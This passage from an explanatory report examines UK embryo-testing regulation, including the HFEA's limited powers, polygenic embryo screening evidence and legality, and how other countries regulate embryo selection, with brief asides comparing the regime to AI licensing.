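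Green's team cited no survey when they said, as supporters often do, that the HFEA has earned the public's trust. The closest figure in their report comes from a 2012 consultation, in which 75% of respondents opposed transferring the agency's functions to larger regulators. But people who answer government consultations are not typical of the public, and some of those who most need the HFEA don't know it exists. One participant told the reviewers that almost none of the people who approach charities for help with fertility treatment had heard of it.

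### Where the powers run out

The HFEA's main complaint is that it lacks moderate sanctions. It can suspend a licence or add conditions only if it has, or suspects it has, grounds to revoke the licence. The HFEA argues that this threshold is very high and that a clinic may therefore keep operating below standard for longer than it should.

The agency also has few options between approving a new procedure and refusing it. It may approve a procedure only if it considers it necessary or desirable, and Green's team noted that some had failed this test even though the HFEA thought they could have helped patients. In *Fertility law needs modernising, says UK regulator*, the HFEA says it would like to authorise trials of low-risk new practices and restrict them if they prove less promising than they first seemed. That would let it require evidence after approval, which it largely cannot do now.

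Its powers are weaker still over add-ons, the extra treatments that many clinics sell alongside IVF, often with little good evidence that they work. The HFEA publishes ratings of the evidence, but some clinics offer treatments with a red rating, and the HFEA cannot stop them if they have told patients about the risks. Clinics don't have to report which add-ons they sell, and the reviewers recommended only a voluntary scheme for collecting the data.

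Baroness Gerada, a GP, included PGT-A among the unnecessary add-ons she described in the June debate. Her view of the test is disputed, but it shows a limit of the list of permitted purposes. PGT-A is lawful under purpose (a) whether or not it makes a particular patient more likely to have a baby. An AI law that licensed models by purpose would have the same weakness unless the regulator also checked how well they worked.

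Online fertility companies largely fall outside HFEA regulation because the HFEA's licences cover physical premises. A virtual clinic can advise patients, book their scans and manage their treatment, while sending them to a licensed clinic for egg collection and embryo transfer. Some of these companies list an "HFEA regulatory fee" in their prices, although the HFEA does not license them.

Apricity, which called itself a virtual IVF clinic, told its patients a few days before Christmas 2024 that it would close on 1 January. Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge described one couple who were waiting for an embryo transfer and did not know what would happen to their embryo. The HFEA had no power to help them, and a minister later said that patients had been advised to complain through trading standards. Apricity managed the whole treatment, but the law did not cover it because it left the regulated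 steps to others. An AI licensing law might similarly not cover a company that builds a product on another firm's model.

If a clinic contests an HFEA decision other than a suspension, the decision does not take effect until the appeals process ends, which can take many months. Clinics have the same right when the HFEA wants to change the standard conditions in every licence, so the threat of a challenge from one clinic can deter the agency from making a change that nearly all the others accept. Such challenges are rare, and Green's team doubted that fixing the process required a new law.

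### The stalled reform

The HFEA published 15 proposals for changing the Act in November 2023. It wanted to inspect good clinics less often and bad ones more, to let clinics appoint deputies to the person responsible, and to impose fines and other sanctions short of closure. It also asked Parliament to extend the Act to online services and to make patient protection an explicit aim, since the Act currently focuses on the embryo. Other proposals covered consent and children's access to information about egg and sperm donors.

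The independent review came out the same month and supported most of these ideas. On fines, the reviewers wanted the HFEA to be able to consider the conduct of a whole chain, not just the clinic that broke the rules. Some respondents to the HFEA's consultation had warned that wealthy clinics would treat fines as a cost of doing business or pass them on to patients.

The reviewers were warier of a proposal to "future proof" the Act by letting Parliament approve major scientific developments through regulations, without reopening the Act. They called it vague and worried that sensitive changes would get less debate. In any law with a closed list, making the list easier to update also makes it easier for a government to add something the public has barely discussed.

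The HFEA began calling for specific reforms in 2020. Baroness Owen told the Lords that she had asked ministers about its powers several times since Apricity closed, and that by January 2026 they still said only that they would decide how to proceed. The King's Speech that year, which set out the government's plans for the session, did not include reform of the Act. In the June debate the minister, Baroness Blake of Leeds, said that the government was considering its options but could not reform the Act in the current session because of limited time and other priorities. Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, urged her to start with a select committee and a draft bill, as happened before the 2008 Act, and warned that the work might take years.

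## What happens when a test can reveal more than the law permits?

A laboratory can now read most of an embryo's genome from a few cells, but a UK clinic may use only results that fit one of the five permitted purposes. The HFEA decided in principle in May 2026 that patients who come in because of one inherited disease may also learn about some others. It maintains that choosing embryos by polygenic score (PGT-P) is illegal. Some patients have avoided that ban by sending their embryos' data to American companies, and a clinic may never find out.

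### One sequence, several legal questions

Older tests revealed little beyond what the laboratory was looking for, such as one family's cystic fibrosis variant. But according to PET (the Progress Educational Trust), the latest versions of PGT-A often sequence each embryo's genome, even though the clinic only wants to know whether the chromosomes are all there.

Suppose a couple asks for PGT-A after two miscarriages. The clinic may use the chromosome count under purpose (a). The same data also show the embryo's sex, which the clinic may not use unless a sex-linked disease runs in the family. If the data were detailed enough, they could also show a breast cancer variant, which the clinic may look for only if there is a particular risk of some inherited abnormality. The clinic could also calculate a diabetes risk score from them, but it may not use that score at all.

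The Act has no "best interests" test that would let a clinic use a finding simply because it would help the patient. In September 2025 the board agreed "by clear majority" that clinics may use additional information if both that information and the original test meet a permitted purpose, according to HFEA minutes (2025). The minutes also note that commercial testing companies often report more than the clinic asked for. The companies could filter the results but choose not to, and they are reluctant to change their reports for British customers. One member noted that the HFEA can do little to clinics that ignore its guidance, and asked whether it could draw up a list of trusted suppliers.

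It can also be unclear which rule applies to a new method. In 2026 a clinic asked about a technology that checks chromosome numbers without a biopsy, and the HFEA's scientific advisers met separately to work out which licensed activity this was (HFEA minutes, 2026). Licence condition T91 lets clinics use non-invasive methods to judge whether an embryo is viable, but they need the HFEA's permission to use such methods to look for a specific genetic abnormality.

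### "Any other" abnormality

Under purpose (b), once there is a particular risk that an embryo has one abnormality, a clinic may establish whether it has "that abnormality or any other gene, chromosome or mitochondrion abnormality". Read literally, this would let the HFEA license a clinic to test the embryos of two cystic fibrosis carriers for all 2,000 or so conditions on the approved list, even if nothing in the family's history suggested a risk of the others.

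This mattered less in January 2016, when the board agreed that clinics could test for more than one approved condition if the patients consented. The list of approved conditions was much shorter then, and testing methods were more expensive and less sophisticated. Cheap sequencing has largely removed that practical limit on testing.

On 20 May 2026, HFEA staff gave the board a paper with two options. Under option (a), clinics could not obtain information on any other approved condition. This would avoid collecting unnecessary data and reduce the risk that patients discard healthy embryos. It would also treat patients more equally, since a couple with a family history of one disease would not gain access to tests that other couples cannot have. Under option (b), clinics could obtain information on some other conditions, and the HFEA would have to say which. It might require patients to discuss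 each condition with a genetic counsellor and tick a box for it, or allow only conditions with a relevant link to the original one.

Staff did not offer the board the option of testing for the whole list. They argued that each additional condition must pose a significant risk to the particular embryo, which depends partly on who the patients are. This is hard to reconcile with the Act, where the criterion is whether "a person with the abnormality" would be at significant risk of serious illness. That depends on how serious the abnormality is, whatever the odds that this embryo has it. Elsewhere the same paper seems to treat a place on the approved list as sufficient. The HFEA has a stronger argument when it relies on its discretion to attach conditions to a licence, and so to permit less than the law would allow.

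The paper's other argument concerned consent. A clinic would need to explain the significance of each condition and offer counselling about its implications. Staff said this would be impossible for more than 2,000 conditions. At five minutes each, the conversation would take over 160 hours. This conclusion depends on requiring separate consent for each disease. A patient could agree in one sitting to tests for a group of conditions, such as fatal metabolic diseases of infancy, though she would understand less about each of them.

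False alarms are another reason for caution. If each test wrongly flagged one healthy embryo in 10,000, and the errors were independent, a laboratory testing for 2,000 conditions would raise at least one false alarm for about 18% of healthy embryos. A couple with three embryos might well lose a healthy one because of a false alarm.

The board thought option (a) too restrictive and agreed to option (b) in principle, according to minutes in the HFEA's July papers. Clinics will have to record their reason for testing for each additional condition. Members were uneasy about where the boundary would fall, and one said that clinics should not look for a disease unless the parents are known to carry a faulty gene. Others suggested asking the National Screening Committee which conditions to include. Members also noticed that option (b) leaves an inequity in place, because a couple testing under purpose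 (a) cannot ask about any additional conditions.

The decision was conditional on seeing the guidance. PET reported that the HFEA's chair had promised, at a conference the previous December, that it would come in 2026. The draft does not list the tests clinics may use, so clinics must decide whether a test satisfies a permitted purpose. The board asked staff to circulate the final draft to all members, three of whom could sign it off. Staff aimed to report back in September, but the HFEA does not appear to have issued the guidance by early December. Ilic (2026), in *Embryo testing*, was still asking in late November where to draw the line.

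### Findings that nobody was looking for

The HFEA distinguishes additional findings, which a clinic seeks, from incidental findings, which turn up by accident. Staff told the board that incidental findings should no longer arise, because laboratories can filter their data. This seems optimistic, since testing companies were choosing not to filter.

Under the approach the board approved, a clinic can tell patients about an unavoidable incidental finding if it meets a permitted purpose. For an inherited disease, the condition must be on the approved list and pose a significant risk to that embryo. If the condition is not on the list but the person responsible at the clinic thinks it is serious, the clinic should apply to the Statutory Approvals Committee. The embryos can usually stay frozen while the committee decides.

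Knowing about an abnormality also changes what the clinic may do. Condition T86, which forbids preferring a seriously affected embryo, applies only to abnormalities that are "known". A clinic can therefore lawfully transfer such an embryo if it never looks at the rest of the genome, but may have to choose another if it finds the abnormality. One board member argued that laboratories cannot avoid collecting the data, so the guidance should tell clinics not to analyse it unnecessarily.

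### How a polygenic score works

Type 2 diabetes, heart disease and schizophrenia, like most common diseases, depend on many genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, and on how and where a person lives. Researchers compare the genomes of people with and without a disease and weight each variant by how strongly it is associated with the disease. To score an embryo, a laboratory counts its copies of each variant (none, one or two), multiplies each count by the variant's weight and adds up the results. Two copies of a variant weighted 0.10 and one copy of a variant weighted 0.05 add 0.25 to the score.

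The laboratory can use the parents' genomes to fill gaps in the embryo's data. The company then ranks the embryos by their risk of one or more diseases. Companies can score embryos for height or intelligence in the same way.

The score only ranks embryos, so converting it into a risk of disease requires a model. *PEStimate* (Klausner, Revital and colleagues, 2026) describes a free calculator based on a standard model. The model assumes that everyone has an underlying liability to a disease, which is the sum of the score, other genetic factors and non-genetic factors. It also assumes that people become ill if their liability exceeds a threshold. The accuracy of the score, written *r*², is the share of the variation in liability that it explains. In the paper's examples, this is 5% for coronary artery disease, 7% for schizophrenia and 25% for type 1 diabetes.

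Embryos from the same couple differ less from one another than unrelated people do. Each embryo's score is the average of its parents' scores plus a random part with a variance of *r*²/2, half the variance of scores in the general population. Klausner and colleagues note that one company's calculator used data on unrelated people and so overestimated the benefit of selection.

### What five embryos can offer

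One of the calculator's examples is a couple who already have a child with type 1 diabetes. Neither parent has the disease, but their scores are in the top 5% and top 15%. They have five embryos with normal chromosomes, each with a 50% chance of leading to a birth if transferred. Choosing the embryo with the lowest score would reduce their next child's risk of the disease from 4.45% without screening to 2.24%.

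The absolute reduction is the fall in risk, 2.21 percentage points. The relative reduction is that fall divided by the starting risk of 4.45%, or about 50%. Among 1,000 couples in the same position, about 45 children would develop the disease without screening and about 22 with it. Around 45 couples would have to screen their embryos to prevent one case, and nobody would know which couple had benefited.

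The claim that screening "halves the risk of diabetes" is therefore true but easy to misunderstand. It would be much more misleading for couples with no family history. At the example's prevalence of 0.15% for type 1 diabetes, more than 1,300 such couples would have to screen to prevent one case, even if screening halved their risk.

The calculator's other examples are less favourable:

| Disease and couple | Risk without screening | Risk with screening | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Couples screened per case prevented |
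|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes, one child affected, five embryos | 4.45% | 2.24% | 2.21 points | 50% | 45 |
| Schizophrenia, one parent affected, four embryos on average | 7.95% | 6.43% | 1.52 points | 19% | 66 |
| Coronary artery disease, family history unknown, two potential births | 8.3% | 7.91% | 0.39 points | 5% | 256 |

The heart disease couple avoid only embryos in the top tenth of genetic risk, while the others choose the embryo with the lowest score, so part of the difference comes from how they choose.

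Earlier studies had predicted relative reductions of up to 50% for common diseases such as schizophrenia, under ideal conditions with many embryos. They assumed that every embryo transferred will be born. In practice many transfers fail, even with normal chromosomes, and an embryo's score matters only if it is born. Using the average number of potential births does not fix the error. A couple with one potential birth has no choice. A second gives them one, but a fifth adds little, so couples with fewer potential births than average lose more than couples with extra ones gain. Klausner and colleagues proved that using the average never underestimates the relative reduction, and found that it overestimates it substantially up to an average of about four or five births per cycle.

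They call their own figures "a crude approximation". The model covers one disease at a time and assumes normal distributions. Scores are also less accurate for people without European ancestry, because most of the research has used European data.

### Do the scores work within families?

A genetic score can predict disease across a population for reasons that don't help in choosing between sibling embryos. If a variant is more common in a region where people have a worse diet, it will seem to affect disease more than it does. Brothers and sisters share their ancestry and usually much of their upbringing, so comparing them is a better test of the variant's own effect.

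*From Genotype to Phenotype* (2021) tested genetic scores for disease and height on tens of thousands of siblings and found that the scores typically kept most of their predictive power. This is good evidence that they capture something real. For disease, though, the paper illustrated this by comparing a sibling who had a high score with one who had a normal score, which is easier than ranking five embryos with similar scores.

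A more recent test had more modest results. In *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) scored 184 Han Chinese women from families in which one sister had breast cancer and another did not. Their best score, built from 263 variants, reached an AUROC of 0.60, so an affected woman would score higher than an unaffected one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Women in the top tenth of scores had about four times the odds of the disease, but the sample was small, and the paper gives two different confidence intervals for that figure, both wide.

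The researchers then applied the score to 1,722 embryos from 310 past cycles of PGT-M. These cycles were promising for selection because over half of PGT-M cycles at the hospital produced at least three embryos suitable for transfer. Choosing by score instead of appearance lowered the chosen embryo's average rank for genetic risk by 12 percentile points, or about 10 after excluding embryos with abnormal chromosomes. When both parents were in the top fifth for genetic risk, 71% of their embryos were too, so even the best available embryo often had a high score. Wang and colleagues stress that a change in rank is not a demonstrated health benefit.

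Nobody has shown directly that polygenic embryo testing (PGT-P) lowers the risk of disease, and doing so for diseases of middle age would take decades. The evidence suggests that it can probably lower the risk of some diseases a little, and occasionally by a useful amount for couples with several embryos and a strong family history.

### Is PGT-P illegal in the UK?

The HFEA says that PGT-P is unlawful in the UK. In *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence* (February 2026), its chief executive, Peter Thompson, argues that the technique fits none of the five permitted purposes. A particular risk arises when patients or their families are known carriers of a serious heritable condition. Thompson says the diseases that PGT-P is claimed to predict would not meet the requirement of significant risk either. According to the HFEA's board papers, PGT-P does not identify a particular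 gene, chromosome or mitochondrial abnormality.

That seems to be the strongest version of the argument, because most variants in a polygenic score are common and healthy people carry many of them, so it would be odd to call any one of them an abnormality. Julia Chain, the HFEA's chair, offered a weaker version at PET's conference in December 2025, saying that PGT-P assesses the likelihood of a condition instead of searching for its presence. Her version is weaker because tests for inherited breast cancer variants also assess a likelihood, and the HFEA approves those.

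Thompson adds that the evidence is poor, citing a January 2026 statement by the American Society for Reproductive Medicine. He also relies on the HFEA's scientific advisers, who concluded in June 2024 that PGT-P could reduce the chance of having a healthy baby, because patients might exclude or discard good embryos over a disease that would never develop. This is a good objection to discarding embryos, but less clearly one to ranking them. Even so, a couple who rank by score may pass over the embryo that looks most likely to implant, because Wang and colleagues found no significant link between an embryo's appearance and its score.

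In a reply that PET published, another commentator pointed out that UK law does not require proof that a technique works. The HFEA's advisers gave PGT-A a red rating in 2019 and a green one in 2023 for reducing miscarriage in most patients, and PGT-A was lawful throughout. The commentator also observed that clinics may offer PGT-A to people with no family history of any condition.

These points show that weak evidence does not make a test illegal, but they do not show that PGT-P fits any permitted purpose. PGT-A needs no family history because purpose (a) doesn't require one. A score that predicted miscarriage would have the best chance of qualifying under (a), and Thompson accepts that PGT-P may have a role in research on miscarriage and failed implantation. Even then, someone would have to show that the score measures an "abnormality". For now the HFEA probably has the law right, and its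 critics' better argument is that the law should change.

### Embryo data sent to American companies

The Guardian reported in December 2025 that American companies were ranking embryos for British couples. One of its sources was Cristina Hickman, the embryologist who founded the London clinic Avenues. Writing for PET, Hickman described two patients there who had paid for PGT-A in the usual way. They used data protection law to get their embryos' raw genetic data from the laboratory, sent it to an American company for polygenic analysis, and then told the clinic. The clinic had no part in the analysis and could not advise them on the results, but it remained responsible for their care.

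The HFEA says that using a foreign company does not get round the ban. Thompson cites condition T88, which bans transferring an embryo after an unauthorised genetic test. He says a clinician who acts on a preference based on PGT-P results would be breaking the law and would face regulatory action.

T88 fits this situation awkwardly. It refers to a test on the embryo or on "any material removed from it", but the American company receives a computer file, so one could argue that the only test took place in the original laboratory, with the HFEA's permission. If the analysis does count as a test, T88 is very severe, because it applies to the embryo itself and not only to the reason for choosing it. A couple who had all five embryos scored would then have none that a UK clinic could transfer, even if they ignored the results. The HFEA's public statements concentrate on selection, which suggests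 it does not intend to apply T88 this strictly. The limits in paragraph 1ZA are a better basis for its position.

The HFEA has also tried to stop the data from leaving the laboratory. It says that data about an embryo are not the patient's personal data if nobody can lawfully use them to make treatment decisions in the UK, so patients have no automatic right to the full sequence. Hickman disagrees and says the laboratory would have broken the law by refusing her patients' request. According to the other reply in PET, the question is open, because genetic data linked to an identifiable patient normally count as personal data, and neither the courts nor the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, has given definitive guidance on embryos.

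The HFEA's reasoning is not very convincing, because whether information is about someone does not usually depend on what that person may do with it. A better argument might be that an embryo's genome is not the patient's own, although it also reveals something about the people whose egg and sperm made the embryo. In May 2026 the board agreed to publish a clear statement of the HFEA's view, and staff were considering making it a term of clinics' agreements with testing companies. A contract term would not settle the legal question, but the laboratory would at least know what the clinic expected.

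Once the data have left, the clinic has little chance of enforcing the rule. Hickman says that clinics' consent forms for thawing an embryo routinely ask patients which one they prefer, and that patients don't have to give a reason. A couple might choose embryo two because of a score, because an embryologist liked its shape, or because two is their lucky number. Hickman told PET that she could not imagine a judge ordering a patient who had asked for embryo one to accept embryo three. Developers of general-purpose AI models have a similar difficulty when users don't explain what they want an answer for.

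The rule also gives clinics a reason not to ask patients about scores. A doctor can grant a request for a particular embryo in good faith, but must refuse if they know the request is based on the scores. Patients who disclose their scores are therefore worse off than those who keep quiet, and both groups lose the chance to have someone at the clinic explain how little the scores may mean.

### Treatment abroad

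UK patients can avoid the problem by having their treatment in another country. Thompson told the Guardian that nothing stops a British couple from seeking PGT-P or IVF overseas. Couples can also go abroad for sex selection, which the United States allows for family balancing. The Whitakers went abroad for tissue matching.

There seem to be no reliable figures on how many people travel for embryo testing or sex selection. The HFEA collects data from licensed UK clinics, so its figures leave out couples who have all their treatment abroad and return pregnant. It has more control when embryos are brought into the UK, because clinics may need its permission to import them. In June 2026, for example, it let a London clinic import embryos from the United States, although the published summary does not include the reason or whether the embryos had been tested. A UK clinic that receives embryos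 from abroad must still follow the rules on selection.

Both sides make claims that depend on these missing figures. If thousands of couples go abroad, the UK's ban mostly moves the practice abroad and favours people who can pay for flights, but if only a few dozen do, the ban prevents nearly all of it. The two patients at Avenues prove that the data route exists but give almost no indication of how many people use it.

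### The case for regulated permission

Hickman wants Parliament to legalise PGT-P under strict conditions. Clinics could use it only for health, and would have to provide counselling and be open about the test's limits. She opposes selection for intelligence or appearance. She founded a fertility clinic and could gain from a new service, but her arguments still deserve an answer.

She thinks the distinction between single-gene and polygenic disease is technical and has no ethical weight. A parent with type 1 diabetes knows what the disease is like, and the law lets other parents screen for breast cancer variants that may never cause cancer. Her argument is persuasive about how serious polygenic diseases can be, but less persuasive about how much screening for them helps. PGT-M can usually identify which embryos have inherited the faulty gene, whereas choosing an embryo by polygenic score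 typically makes a small difference to a risk that was already low.

Her other main argument is that patients are already using PGT-P, so regulation would make it safer. It would for patients who would have sent their data abroad anyway, but if clinics could offer PGT-P, many more people would probably buy it. Klausner and colleagues cite surveys in which the public approves of polygenic screening and is interested in using it, while professionals are reluctant to offer it. They also list possible harms that would grow with use, including unnecessary IVF, discarded embryos, patients overwhelmed by choices, and stigma for people with the diseases concerned. Nobody knows how many people use PGT-P now or how many would start if it were permitted, so it is unclear whether permitting it would reduce harm overall.

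Both replies say that Parliament should decide. The most useful of Hickman's precedents is mitochondrial donation, which uses a donor's egg to prevent a child from inheriting mitochondrial disease. Parliament legalised it in 2015. Clinics may use it only for that purpose, and the HFEA considers each application individually. Under a similar scheme for PGT-P, the HFEA could approve couples like the one in the diabetes example, who could reduce a serious risk by more than two percentage points, and refuse those whose embryos are at ordinary risk. Couples who wanted to rank their embryos by height or IQ would still have a reason to send the data abroad.

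## How do other countries regulate embryo selection?

Most countries that regulate embryo testing forbid sex selection for social reasons and limit testing largely to serious disease, but they disagree about who should decide which diseases count. Siermann, van der Schoot and colleagues, in *Ready for polygenic risk scores?*, compared seven European countries as their laws stood in September 2023 and found three models:

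- In the medical indication model, a national body considers each new condition, and later patients can rely on its approval. The UK and the Netherlands work this way.
- In the individual requests model, an official body considers every couple's request, even if it approved a test for the same disease last week. France and Germany have this system.
- In the clinical assessment model, the law sets outer limits and doctors decide what falls within them, as in Belgium, Italy and Spain.

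Many countries mix regulatory models. Spain, for example, leaves most tests to doctors, but a national commission must authorise testing embryos for a tissue match with a sick sibling. In Norway, every couple who want an embryo test must apply to a national office.

Canada and the Australian state of Victoria are worth studying for a different reason. Each set up a dedicated agency and later abolished it.

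### The Netherlands

The Netherlands shares the UK's model but has no equivalent of the HFEA. A clinic needs a licence from the health minister to carry out PGT, and only the university hospital in Maastricht has one. Other clinics can take part by agreement with Maastricht.

When a couple asks about a new condition, a team at the hospital discusses the case and then consults a national committee of geneticists, gynaecologists, ethicists and a representative of patient groups. The committee mainly considers how serious the disease is and whether doctors can treat it. It answers either "yes, provided that" or "no, except", but the hospital makes the final decision for that couple and can make an exception after a no. A yes also covers later couples with the same genetic predisposition.

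The Dutch rules allow embryo testing only when there is a high risk of a serious genetic condition, which makes them stricter than the UK's in some ways. Maastricht does not offer PGT-A, and tissue matching is lawful only if the same test also protects the new child from a serious disease. The Whitakers, whose son's anaemia had probably arisen by chance, would have had to go abroad under the Dutch rules too.

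Giving one hospital the only licence probably makes supervision much easier, but this arrangement would be hard to copy in a country with as many private clinics as the UK.

### Germany and France

Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 did not mention PGT, but lawyers generally read it as a ban because it did not let doctors discard embryos. Doctors could test only polar bodies, small cells that an egg sheds as it matures. These carry only the mother's genes, so testing them cannot detect a disease inherited from the father. In 2005 and 2006 a gynaecologist tested embryos for three couples anyway, and in 2010 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that he had not broken the law.

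The German parliament banned PGT in 2011, with two exceptions. A couple may use it if their genes create a high risk of a serious hereditary disease in their child, or if there is a high risk of stillbirth or miscarriage. An independent state-level ethics commission must approve each case, and licensed centres carry out the tests. The centres report anonymised data on every request to a national registry, including requests the commissions refuse.

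Couples can challenge a refusal in the administrative courts. In November 2020 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for a woman whom the Bavarian commission had turned down. Her partner carried the gene for myotonic dystrophy type 1, an inherited muscle disease. The court held that judges can decide for themselves whether a disease is serious enough. British judges gave the HFEA more discretion in the Hashmi case.

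In France, a couple can have their embryos tested only if they have a high probability of having a child with a severe and incurable disease. A doctor at one of five PGT centres must first confirm this, and someone in the immediate family must already have the genetic abnormality. A regional centre for prenatal diagnosis, whose staff range from geneticists to psychiatrists, then decides whether to allow the test. It can consider how much the parents might suffer as well as the disease itself. A national agency, the Agence de la biomédecine, oversees fertility treatment and authorises tissue matching itself.

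France has chosen not to list approved conditions, out of concern that a list would stigmatise people who have them. Critics of the UK's list make the same objection. But couples in France cannot look up whether a disease qualifies, and without published approvals it is harder to notice if two regional centres treat the same disease differently.

### Where doctors decide

Italy has the clinical assessment model largely because its courts dismantled a much stricter law. That law, passed in 2004, restricted IVF to infertile couples, let clinics create no more than three embryos at a time, and required them to transfer every viable one at once. Testing embryos was pointless if clinics had to transfer all the viable ones, and officials read the law as a ban on testing.

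An Italian regional court rejected the implied ban on PGT in 2008, and the Constitutional Court struck down the three-embryo rule the next year. In 2012 a fertile couple who wanted to avoid having a child with cystic fibrosis won at the European Court of Human Rights, partly because Italian law was inconsistent. It allowed a woman to end a pregnancy because of cystic fibrosis but not to choose an embryo without the disease. The Constitutional Court opened PGT to fertile couples in 2015. It used the severity standard in the abortion law, which refers to significant abnormalities that could endanger the woman's physical or mental health. No public body decides which diseases meet that standard.

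Spain's 2006 law sets a narrower standard. It allows testing for diseases that are serious, appear early and have no treatment, and for abnormalities that could make an embryo unviable. Yet Spanish clinics have tested for Huntington's disease, which usually appears in middle age, and for inherited breast cancer variants. Clinics must ask the national commission about uncertain cases, so it may have approved some of these tests. Even so, they show how broadly clinics can interpret a legal standard when they apply it themselves.

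Belgium's 2007 law prohibits "eugenic selection" and non-medical sex selection and sets conditions for tissue matching, but otherwise does not restrict the purpose of testing. Each fertility centre must work with a centre for human genetics, and their staff decide which requests to accept.

According to Siermann and colleagues, PGT-P for disease seems to be lawful in Belgium, and the laws in Italy and Spain may leave room for it. But they thought clinics were unlikely to offer it soon, because European professional societies oppose it, and one has called it "an unproven, unethical practice". Their forecast is reasonable for the near term, but a society can change its position much faster than a parliament can change a law.

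Switzerland banned PGT until September 2017, when a new law took effect after two national referendums. Doctors decide there too, but they must apply an unusually precise test. The disease must be serious, likely to appear before the age of 50 and without an effective treatment, and the couple must state in writing that they cannot reasonably be expected to accept the risk. Swiss clinics may also check embryos for chromosome abnormalities that could stop them from developing. The statute sets a fixed age limit, whereas the HFEA's committee weighs the age of onset case by case. A woman whose family tends to develop cancer at 52 may find the Swiss limit arbitrary.

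### India and Japan

*From Global Perspectives to Local Solutions* (Vance, 2025) contrasts India, which regulates PGT explicitly by statute, with the United States, which has no federal law on its use. India mainly aims to prevent sex selection. A 1994 law against using prenatal tests to identify girls has covered embryos since 2003. It lists the abnormalities that clinics may test for, including sex-linked diseases, and requires clinics to register with local authorities. A 2021 law on fertility treatment repeats the ban on sex selection and provides for prison sentences.

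The ban has not ended the preference for sons. India's census counted 927 girls for every 1,000 boys under seven in 2001, and 918 in 2011. A later national survey found that 929 girls were born for every 1,000 boys in the five years before 2019–21, up from 919 in the previous survey. About 950 would be normal. These figures are weak evidence about embryo testing, because most sex selection in India happens through ultrasound and abortion, which are far cheaper than IVF. They also cannot show how many more girls would be missing without the law.

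Japan has no statute on PGT. The Japan Society of Obstetrics and Gynecology, a professional body, reviews each request to test for a single-gene disease. For years it generally limited testing to diseases that would seriously affect a child before adulthood, but it relaxed this limit in 2022. In 2004 the society expelled a doctor in Kobe who had tested embryos without its approval, some of them for sex selection. He kept his medical licence and went on testing. Japan has a central approval process much like a regulator's, but a doctor who ignores it risks losing only membership of the society.

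### Canada's agency and the Supreme Court

Canada planned an agency much like the HFEA. A royal commission recommended one in 1993, along with bans on several practices. In 1995 the health minister asked doctors and researchers to refrain voluntarily from nine practices, including sex selection for non-medical reasons. *Legal Status at the Federal Level of Assisted Human Reproduction in Canada* (Norris and Tiedemann, 2011) describes the bills that then failed before Parliament passed the Assisted Human Reproduction Act in March 2004.

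The Act banned some activities outright, such as human cloning, paying surrogates and choosing an embryo's sex without a medical reason. It allowed others only with a licence. Section 10, which mattered most to fertility clinics, required a licence to work with human eggs, sperm or embryos. The new agency, set up in 2006, was supposed to issue these licences and inspect the clinics.

Nelson, in *Comparative Perspectives on the Regulation of Assisted Reproductive Technologies*, compared the planned agency with the HFEA that year and doubted that the agency could regulate the field effectively. Her prediction was never tested, because licensing depended on regulations and the government completed only those on consent in the agency's lifetime. Meanwhile, Quebec challenged much of the Act in court.

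Canada's constitution leaves health care mostly to the provinces but gives the federal Parliament power over criminal law. Parliament can therefore ban a harmful practice nationwide and allow exceptions, but it cannot use this power simply to set national standards for a branch of medicine. Quebec accepted the Act's main outright bans but argued that the licensing system simply set such standards. Quebec's Court of Appeal agreed in 2008.

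The federal government appealed, and in December 2010 the Supreme Court split three ways. Chief Justice McLachlin and three colleagues would have upheld all the disputed provisions. She reasoned that the Act's main purpose was to prevent immoral and dangerous uses of human embryos, eggs and sperm, and that licensing was "about separating good from bad". Justices LeBel and Deschamps, with two others, would have struck them all down. They saw fertility treatment as a growing and beneficial branch of medicine, and held that Parliament was trying to regulate it as a health service.

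That left Justice Cromwell with the deciding vote on each section in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Assisted Human Reproduction Act* (2010). He sided with McLachlin on the rules about donors' consent, underage donors and the reimbursement of donors and surrogates. He sided with the other four justices on section 10 and on the requirement to work in licensed premises. The ruling therefore left the bans in place but removed most of what the agency was meant to license.

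The agency survived the ruling because Quebec had not challenged the sections that created it, and a licence for reimbursing donors and surrogates also survived. But the government closed the agency through a 2012 budget law that also repealed the invalid sections. The health minister took over enforcement, while Health Canada, the federal health department, remained responsible for drafting regulations and has since introduced rules on the safety of donated sperm and eggs. Provinces can regulate clinics themselves, and some commentators feared that laws would differ between provinces and encourage patients to travel.

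No federal body now approves embryo tests in Canada, so clinics largely decide what to test for. Social sex selection is still banned, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. It is hard to judge how well Canada enforces the ban. In a 2015 update, Norris and Tiedemann reported at least one prosecution under the Act, in which a consultant and her company were fined $60,000 over payments to surrogates and egg donors.

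### Victoria's agency and what replaced it

Victoria stopped licensing embryo tests long before it abolished its fertility agency. Its first regulator, the Infertility Treatment Authority, licensed clinics and had to approve new uses of PGT, such as tissue matching, in advance. In 2010, a new law replaced licensing with a lighter registration system run by the Victorian Assisted Reproductive Treatment Authority (VARTA). VARTA then confirmed it would not regulate PGT, which left most decisions to clinics working under national guidelines, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Changes to PGD regulation in Victoria, Australia*. Victoria had no official list of conditions for about the next 14 years, although it still had a fertility agency.

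Sex selection was, and still is, an exception. If a doctor is satisfied that choosing an embryo's sex would completely avoid passing on a genetic disease, a clinic may do so without outside approval. If it would only reduce the risk, the family needs approval from the Patient Review Panel, a separate statutory body. Parents of an autistic boy might want a girl, for example, because doctors diagnose autism less often in girls. They would have to apply to the panel with a diagnosis from an independent professional.

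Five panel members hear each case, usually in under an hour by video call, and at least one must have expertise in child protection. The Patient Review Panel's *Applications for approval of sex selection* (2026) states that the interests of the future child come before those of the parents, and that the panel may refuse requests unrelated to avoiding a serious disease. Families who are refused have 28 days to apply to a state tribunal for a review. Anyone who breaks the ban faces up to two years in prison.

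Victoria announced in December 2023 that it would move VARTA's work to a new Health Regulator inside the health department. A government statement on state politician Lily D'Ambrosio's website said this would bring fertility treatment into line with other health care and give the regulator tougher powers. The change took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the Victorian Department of Health's *Assisted reproductive treatment reform*.

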